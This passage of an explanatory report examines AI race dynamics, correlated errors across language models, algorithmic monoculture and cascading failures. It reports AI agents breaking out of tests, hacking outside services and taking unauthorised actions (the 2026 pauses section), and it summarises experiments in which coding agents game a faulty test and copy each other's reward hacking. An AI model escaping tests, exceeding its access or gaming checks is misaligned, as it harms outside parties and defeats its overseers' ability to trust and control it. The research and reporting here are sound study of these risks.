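*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a simple race in pairs. Safe development moved a player one step per round. Unsafe development moved them a step and a half and paid more, but it increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The data supported neither the researchers' prediction that players would take more care when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, nor their prediction that people with more appetite for risk would play less safely.

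In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so, with odds roughly 1.8 times as high. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker. The effect of a player's position was statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The risk in this game fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment measured how people react to a reckless rival but not how willing they are to endanger everyone else.

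### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

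Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two incidents of its own, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a further pause from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

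All of this is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a comfortable lead can take precautions. But by the companies' own reckoning, the delays were a large competitive disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

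One possible explanation is that safety helps companies compete, contrary to the model's central assumption. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to show more concern for safety while both were reportedly preparing to go public. Amodei has long argued for such a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

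The summer's two pauses came close together, but this is weak evidence that restraint spreads from one company to another, because the pauses had many causes in common. Both companies' agents had attacked real systems, and both companies traced the problem partly to the environments in which they trained their models. Employees of both had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,386 signatories that warned of "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

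It is better evidence that accidents can produce restraint. This stabilising feedback works only if people can see the accident and are still able to respond. The November delay tests the race model more directly, since Amodei says no incident prompted it, but it is only one decision, as described by the person who made it.

The delay may also have gained very little time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the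 previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures are also modelled estimates, but they suggest that a pause's length is a poor measure of its effect.

### Many independent decisions

The race models assume that companies serve their own interests. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that trouble can arise even among actors who want only the common good. Suppose several labs could each publish a dangerous method, publishing it would be a mistake, and each lab relies on its own judgment. If each of 20 labs has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the formula for the town's independent breakdowns gives a 64% chance that someone publishes, because the most optimistic lab decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to auctions,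 where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Under the unilateralist's curse alone, the labs' risks add up but don't compound, because no lab makes another lab's mistake more likely. Competition can make them compound if one lab's release makes its rivals less willing to hold back.

The curse weakens when the labs make the same errors. If all 20 relied on the same flawed safety test and always went wrong together, at least one would publish in only 5% of cases. A shared cause lowers the risk here, unlike in the town, because one lab's failure is enough to do all the damage.

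Requiring agreement also lowers the risk of a mistaken release, from 64% to 26% if two labs must consent to publication and to 8% if three must. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning actors give some weight to what the group would decide. But requiring agreement can also block good ideas. If each of the 20 labs had a veto and wrongly used it 5% of the time, the group would stop a beneficial publication in 64% of cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique, quotes Bostrom and colleagues' acknowledgement that historical experience does not clearly support the principle.

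The curse matters more for AI when more actors can make the decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies it to AI development and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer organisations can train a model near the frontier. If three labs each have the same 5% error rate, the chance of a mistaken release is 14%. But labs make such decisions repeatedly, and if each makes four a year, the chance of at least one mistaken release in a year is 46%.

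The 5% figure is invented, and the evidence so far for the curse in AI consists of arithmetic and some suggestive cases. One is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI decided how to run its test and other companies, which had no say, suffered the break-in.

### How long a capability stays with one company

A company's newest capability can reach others in several ways. If the company sells access to the model, customers get the capability on the day of release, with the company's filters in place. Another developer may publish the weights of a similar model, which are the numbers that make it work. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run that model and remove its safeguards. A fall in price can put an expensive capability within reach of a petty criminal. Spies can steal the weights, and rivals can use distillation, which means training their own model on a better model's answers.

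The delay between a capability's first appearance and its wider spread gives everyone else time to prepare. Amodei estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. This is an executive's estimate made while arguing for a policy, not a measurement. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so the estimate is also a rough guide to how soon people could run something like today's best model without its maker's permission.

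A proper measurement would take a fixed set of dangerous tasks and record when the first closed model could do them, when the first downloadable model could, and when an ordinary computer could run that downloadable model. Those dates might be far apart, and a single figure for "the lag" hides how much sooner a state with a warehouse of chips could run the model than an individual with a laptop.

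As AI spreads, a company's progress increases the risk from individuals and foreign governments. The North Korean hackers in DiMolfetta's report use commercial AI platforms, so they did not have to build their own model. But the spread of AI also helps defenders, who can use the same models to find flaws in their software.

Open publication can even slow a race. If all three labs in Gan's model publish their findings immediately, none can get ahead, and each bears the full danger that its research adds. They then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real publication falls well short of this, because labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Gan's model also counts only the risk that AI escapes control, so it leaves out the criminals who would benefit from open publication.

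The lag also limits what one country can achieve by slowing down. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese labs gain part of their capability through distillation and theft. To the extent that this is right, a slowdown also lowers the risk from actors who never agreed to it, though a Chinese developer that does most of its own research would still catch up.

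### What governments do in response

Misuse by individuals can lead governments to create new risks. Suppose criminals plan an attack with a chatbot, and the government orders AI companies to store every conversation for the police. The archive might help the police catch the next attacker, but it would also let hackers, or a less scrupulous government, see what millions of people had asked. The government might also conclude from the attack that it needs AI weapons before its enemies have them. Both scenarios are plausible, but they are supported mainly by argument rather than evidence.

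The argument about secrecy is better supported. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* holds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and that racing hinders joint safety research by China and the United States. Secrecy helps protect against theft. But if a government responds to stolen weights by classifying its companies' research, it also hides their progress from rivals, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Classifying the research could therefore delay criminals from getting a capability but also speed up the race to build the next one.

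Even a government's safety work can create risk, as the British test of Anthropic's model did. But the incident also helped reduce risk, because it was one of the two that led Anthropic to pause.

Accidents can prompt governments to regulate, but the American response to the incidents of 2026 was milder. On 29 September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It sets no penalties and no limits on the speed of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)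 summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accidents may well have helped to bring the accord about, but the order of events does not prove it.

Gan's model gives reason to expect that audits alone would have limited benefit. If every lab in the model raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. Under a rule that also limits speed, the same increase lowers the risk to 4%. The difference is partly because labs that feel safer race faster, and raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%.

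The same reaction weakens the benefit of shared defences. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to review their incidents. If one company learns from such a review how another's agents escaped, it can fix the same weakness before its own agents find it. But in Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive for every lab, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Nobody has measured how much of the gain is lost in practice.

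Agreements between governments could remove some of the pressure to race. A summary published by Fudan University in Shanghai reports the argument that a lab that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so any pause should cover leading labs in several countries and include verification. American and Chinese leaders have taken some steps towards limits. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

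The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The talks show that rivals in a race can discuss restraint, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out, but neither government has accepted a limit that the other could check. The incident channel may matter more than the statements. If it lets each country learn quickly what has gone wrong in the other, an accident in one could make both more careful.

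## Shared models and suppliers as a cause of simultaneous failure

A bank in Toronto and a hospital in Lisbon may have no dealings with each other, yet both can fail on the same morning if their software relies on the same AI model. Two different models can also fail together. They may have learned from the same training data and so repeat the same mistake. They may run in one company's data centres, which a single fault can shut down, or on one maker's chips, which may all have the same design flaw. A customer may know only the company that bills it, and so be unaware of these shared dependencies.

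Insurers have a strong interest in finding such links, because they can pay claims out of premiums only if their customers don't all suffer losses at once. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on the subject, based on 36 interviews with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report distinguishes two risks. Concentration risk comes from depending on the same supplier, and buying from several companies does not remove it if they all rent the same model or data centre. Correlation risk comes from systems that keep running but make similar bad decisions because they have similar data, assumptions or logic.

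Correlation is harder to spot because there is no outage. Cueto (2026) reports in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that the pattern might emerge only through claims, complaints or lawsuits against organisations with no obvious connection. The researchers also suggest watching the insurance market, where rising premiums, lower limits and new exclusions could be early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable.

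The interviews did not measure how often AI systems fail together or what that costs, and most of the interviewees work for a company that sells insurance. The report is therefore better evidence of what insurers worry about than of how large the risk is. Cueto also cites a finding by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics that the hundred largest American companies report 24% more causal links between their risks than in 2019. Their risks may have become more connected, or the companies may just be looking harder for connections.

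### How often different models make the same mistake

Correlation between models is easier to measure, because researchers can put the same questions to all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of answers to multiple-choice questions. One, run by Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at the questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on most of the right answers anyway.

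When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Mixing suppliers helped surprisingly little, since two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on HELM than comparable models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. Agreement was about 5 points higher when one model in a pair was more accurate by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much accuracy varies between models). One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

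Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A wrong answer that is nearly right attracts anyone who is unsure, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Answer keys can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. But such cases were rare, and all the models got the same 160 questions wrong. People also fall for the same tempting wrong answers, so a human baseline would help. Kim and colleagues cite one for creative tasks, where Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that language models' responses resemble each other much more than people's do.

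Shared errors make a majority vote of models less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is higher than the HELM figure, but the tests were different, so it does not show that models have become more alike. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time.

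Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having one AI model check another. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is more accurate than whatever it replaced.

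In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a program available to both. The recruiters make independent errors. The program is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining name on its list.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Two of three candidates are suitable and one is not. A recruiter ranks the unsuitable candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% of the time and last 50% of the time. The program never ranks that candidate first, but ranks them second half the time and last half the time. Recruiters and program alike put the two suitable candidates in random order. A firm's chance of hiring the unsuitable candidate is then:

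| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 24% | 27.5% |
| Firm uses the program | 10% | 25% |

Each firm does better with the program whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 25% chance of a bad hire, compared with 24% if both had used their recruiters. The program cuts the risk for the firm that hires first from 20% to zero, but raises it for the firm that hires second from 28% to 50%. The second firm has to take the second name on a list its rival has already used, whereas its own recruiter would have given it a fresh opinion.

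Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate program produces this outcome if two conditions hold:

- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list. This makes an independent opinion valuable.
- The firm that hires second does better if its rival's ranking is less accurate, since a poor judge of candidates leaves better ones behind.

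The theorem concerns programs that are modestly better than the recruiters, since a nearly perfect one would serve both firms well. Even then the loss can be small, as it is in the example. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much a similar hiring market can lose when firms share advice or act selfishly in other ways, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The limit applies to the total loss and does not show who bears it.

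### Rejection by every employer

A job applicant can usually recover from one employer's mistake by applying to another. This fails if every employer makes the same mistake about the same person. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and measure it as

*H* = P(every decision-maker fails the same person) / (*f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> × … × *f*<sub>k</sub>)

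where *f*<sub>i</sub> is the share of people whom decision-maker *i* fails. The bottom of the fraction is what independence would predict. If four employers each reject half of their applicants independently, one applicant in 16 is rejected by all four. If they all use one program with the same criteria, half of the applicants are, and *H* is 8. (Bommasani and colleagues call each such case a "systemic failure", although the hiring system as a whole keeps working.)

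They tested whether sharing components raises *H*. Sharing training data reliably raised it on three fairness datasets. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results that depended on the method of adaptation. Training only a simple final layer on top of the model consistently gave more uniform outcomes than fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself. So two firms that build on the same model may still reject quite different people.

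Human recruiters also share prejudices, but to different degrees. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, which left applicants a better chance at the others. HireVue, a hiring software vendor, had 700 client companies in 2021. Clients' decisions may still vary if they adapt the software to their own needs, so the number of clients alone is not enough to determine how many people all of them reject.

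Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. They had up to 20 firms screen applicants for the same job with language models picked at random, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently and at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

The results were more favourable to sharing when each firm could hire only one person and had to move down its list if an applicant turned it down. With a single shared model, the applicants it ranked highest received many offers and took the one they liked best. On average, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better than when firms used different models. Sending more applications also helped less. Under random hiring, someone who sent 30 applications was seven times as likely to find a job as someone who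 sent one, but only twice as likely when every firm used the same model.

But the applicants whom human raters had scored highest were less likely to be hired when firms shared a model than when their models differed, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. Firms did best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models make more similar errors than a random selection does, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Kim and colleagues picked the shared model at random, so they did not test the harder case, in which it is also the best one.

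### Cheating that spreads between agents

Two models can repeat the same error without any contact, but agents that work together can also pass bad behaviour to each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to pass. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

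When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Those two figures alone do not prove that cheating spread. The agents were all copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and some problems may lead to more cheating than others. Several teammates could therefore have cheated independently, with the problem as a common cause. To test this, Vaid wrote the record himself in later experiments and changed one thing at a time. With a single accepted cheat in the record, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, up from 44% without one. Two other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing one. GPT-4.1's rate went up from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6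 Terra's from 17% to 58%. The model and the problems stayed the same in each comparison, so the teammate's cheat must have caused the increase. This is contagion, a form of interaction in which one agent's failure makes another's more likely.

The experiments also included a shared cause of cheating, a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that read it while working alone, 30 cheated. A company that gave all its agents that sentence would have many of them cheat at once, even if they never communicated.

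Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates, all six of whom failed the faulty test. The spread also depended heavily on the task. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

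These networks are more like agents inside one company than like competing companies, which do not usually open each other's files and often use different models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A network of mixed models might therefore resist the spread of cheating better, but Vaid did not test one. He also notes other researchers' finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

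Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat, but the effect was weaker when only notes passed from one agent to another. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Agents at different companies usually share less than that.

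Competing firms most resemble Vaid's teams when they can all see what a common judge accepts. If a regulator approves a product that exploits a flaw in a safety test, and the method becomes public, rivals learn both how to pass and that they can get away with it. People may respond similarly, as players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game seemed to after an opponent's reckless move. But that game had no shared test, so the argument that such behavior spreads between firms is still mostly an analogy.

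### Repairing a shared fault once

Defenders of shared models can reply that a shared fault needs only one repair. Suppose a fault in a shared model disrupts 1,000 firms for one day before the supplier fixes it, so the firms lose 1,000 days in total. If each firm had built its own model and needed ten days to fix its own fault, they would have lost 10,000 days. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that improving a shared component benefits everyone who builds on it.

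The argument is weaker when the firms back each other up, as the town's medical programs do. Closing all of a country's pharmacies on the same day could do more harm than closing each for ten days at different times.

The repair itself can also go wrong. Cueto notes that in 2024 a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices. That failure did not involve AI, but any channel that can deliver a repair to everyone at once can deliver a mistake just as quickly. A supplier can reduce this danger by sending each update to a few customers first, but the others then have the old fault for longer.

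Somebody also has to notice the fault, and while an outage is obvious, a model can misjudge one kind of loan application for years undetected. A bank might compare its model's decisions with those of a second model, but this reveals an error only when the two disagree. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer most of the time. When models from several companies share an error, no single supplier can correct it for everyone. People who have downloaded a model's published weights can also keep using the faulty version after the developer releases a better one.

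Correcting a fault may not undo its effects on other systems. In one of Vaid's experiments, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was labeled "accepted". Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which would stop many cheats before other agents could learn that they work.

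Zurich advises companies to trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and to test whether they can keep critical work going, override the AI or switch to an alternative. For the town with three medical programs, that means finding out whose model and whose data centre a second supplier rents before paying that supplier.

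## How a local failure spreads through connected systems

Suppose the town finds a second supplier with its own model and data centre. The data centre needs electricity, and the power company may use that supplier's AI to control its grid. A fault in the data centre could then black out part of the town, which would switch off more computers and leave more of the grid without control. How far the failure spreads depends on the size of the first fault and on how the grid and the computers rely on each other.

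### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this kind of loop. Picture one network of power stations and another of the computers that control them. Each station relies on one computer for control, and that computer relies on the same station for power. Random links also join stations to stations and computers to computers. A cascade then runs as follows:

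1. Some power stations, picked at random, fail.
2. The surviving stations may no longer all connect to each other. Only those in the largest connected group keep working.
3. Computers that have lost their station fail. Of the rest, only those in the largest connected group of computers keep working.
4. Stations that have lost their computer fail, which may cut off further stations. The process repeats until a round brings no new failures.

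Let *p* be the share of stations that survive the first blow, and let *k* be the average number of links that each station or computer has within its own network. If the networks are very large, the share *S* of stations still working at the end is the largest solution of

*S* = *p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kS*</sup>)<sup>2</sup>

The expression in brackets is the chance of having at least one link to the working group. It is squared because a station and its computer each need such a link. Without the square, the equation would describe a grid that needed no computers.

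If its stations have four links each (*k* = 4), a grid on its own shrinks gradually and loses its last large connected group when fewer than 1/*k*, or 25%, of its stations survive the initial failure. For the interdependent pair, that threshold is 2.4554/*k*, or 61%. (The paper's abstract misprints the constant as 2.445.) At the threshold, 1.2564/*k*, or 31%, of each network still works, but just below it both networks fail completely.

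| Stations that fail at first | Still working, grid alone | Still working, grid and computers interdependent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the initial damage from 38% to 39% destroys everything that would have survived. Slow erosion could bring a system to the same threshold without any large single failure. The collapse can also look harmless for a while. If 40% of the stations fail at first, the working share falls to 53% after the first round of disconnections, then to 43%, 39% and 36%. The losses slow to less than two percentage points a round, and an engineer might well conclude that the worst was over. But the losses then speed up again, and by the fifteenth round nothing works. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010),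 a review of this research, shows the same plateau and sudden drop in simulated networks of 128,000 nodes.

Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make a single network robust against random failures. They give much less protection when networks depend on each other, because a hub in one network may rely on a node with few links in another. At the same average number of links, interdependent networks with large hubs therefore collapse after fewer random failures than those whose links are spread evenly.

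The model assumes that a station without its computer fails completely and at once. Havlin and colleagues also describe a version in which some nodes can work without a partner, as a server with an emergency generator can. The collapse is still abrupt when 80% of nodes need their partner, but gradual when only 10% do. If half the nodes in each network had a backup, losing 40% of the stations would leave 51% of the stations and 72% of the computers working, instead of none.

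Evidence that real systems behave this way is thin. Buldyrev and colleagues report excellent agreement between their theory and simulations, but the simulations follow the same rules as the theory, so the agreement supports the algebra without testing the assumptions. The standard real example is the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003. Researchers modeled the country's power stations and communication servers, linked each server to the nearest station, and removed one station. In their model, four servers lost power, three more lost contact with the main group, and failures spread back and forth between the two networks until more than half the system was down. They did this after the blackout, assumed which server relied on which station, and left out overloaded power lines and repair crews. The model is a good explanation of how two networks that are sturdy on their own can be fragile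 when they depend on each other, but the Italian case does not show that it could have forecast the blackout.

### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

Extra links within a network always help in this model. Links between banks can help or harm, because a loan that lets one bank share its losses also exposes another bank to them. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows when such links do more harm than good.

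In their model, *n* banks have each borrowed as much from the others as they have lent. Each bank earns *a* and owes *v* to outsiders whom it must pay first, such as depositors and staff, so it has *a* − *v* to spare. One bank then suffers a loss. If a bank cannot pay its debts in full, it defaults and has to abandon its long-term investments, which are then worth nothing. As long as the banks' debts to each other are large enough for losses to spread at all, the outcome turns on whether the loss is larger than

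*n*(*a* − *v*)

which is the spare money of all the banks together. Below this threshold, the safest arrangement is for every bank to lend equally to every other. The most dangerous is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to a single neighbour, who has to bear the whole loss. Above the threshold, the fully linked network becomes as dangerous as the ring, and separate groups of banks with few debts between them do better.

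Suppose ten banks each earn 12 and owe outsiders 11, which leaves each with 1 to spare. The number of banks that default is then:

| Loss at one bank | All ten linked equally | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 11 | 10 | 5 |

Suppose each bank can absorb a loss of 1 and passes anything beyond that to other banks in equal shares. A bank that loses 9 then passes on 8. Nine other banks can absorb their shares of 0.89 each, but if there are only four, each share is 2, which is too much. If the first bank loses 11, it passes on 10, and even nine banks cannot absorb their shares of 1.11 each.

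In the last row, separating the groups saves five banks, but partly at the expense of depositors and other outsiders at the bank first hit. They lose 6 if the groups are separate and only 1 if all ten banks are linked.

*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, finds the same trade-off in several other models. The better arrangement depends on how often large losses occur. In the example, linking all ten banks causes fewer defaults on average if losses of 11 are less than 0.8 times as common as losses of 9. But losing every bank at once would probably do more than ten times the harm of losing one, which weakens the case for linking them.

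Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, illustrate the trade-off of connecting systems with 100 ladders, each of which has a one-in-ten chance of falling. If the ladders stand apart, the chance that all of them fall is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. If somebody ties them together, each ladder is much less likely to fall, but there is a real chance that they all fall at once. A long period without a fall would not show that the tied ladders were safe.

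Acemoglu and colleagues present their result as confirming a conjecture that Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England made in 2009, just after the financial crisis, so the theory followed the event it explains. It also fits the Continental Illinois calculation, in which the likely losses were small compared with the other banks' capital, but that case was already three decades old.

Two of the model's limits matter for AI. It covers losses on direct debts but leaves out falling asset prices, which Haldane and May found more dangerous. Its results also depend on default, which makes a bank's losses spill over suddenly once its spare money runs out. In models of supply chains where each firm passes on disruption in proportion to what it receives, the same researchers found that the risk of a large downturn depended on whether a few firms were much more connected than the rest, not on the density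 of links. Applying either result to AI requires knowing whether AI failures pass from one organisation to the next in proportion to their size or only after a threshold.

### Normal accidents and their critics

The models of networks and banks start from a complete map of who relies on whom, but engineers in a real plant may discover a connection only when it causes an accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory around this problem after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a small local fault grew into a crisis while the operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor.

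Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions allow failures to combine in ways that nobody planned for or can quickly understand, and tight coupling means each step follows the last so closely that people have no time to intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though he accepted that they might be rare.

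On this view, adding safety devices may not help, because each device also adds complexity. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that backups have limits, citing the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. But the first seal's failure led the second to fail, and confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

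Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers on "high-reliability organisations" replied that some people run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and credited the good records to habits such as treating small failures as warnings, distrusting simple explanations and letting the people with the most relevant experience make decisions in a crisis.

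Leveson and colleagues think both camps misjudged the systems they studied. Perrow's chart of industries puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He placed mining and manufacturing in safer parts of the chart, although mines, refineries and chemical plants have had many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

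The reply from high-reliability research has a similar flaw. Designers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled, so it doesn't show that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

The losses of the shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* only weakly confirm Perrow's analysis, though an encyclopedia entry, *Normal Accidents*, says they largely confirm it. His theory predicts that accidents will happen sooner or later, but not when or how often, so it fits any accident and any number of years without one. His ranking of industries can be checked, and it did badly.

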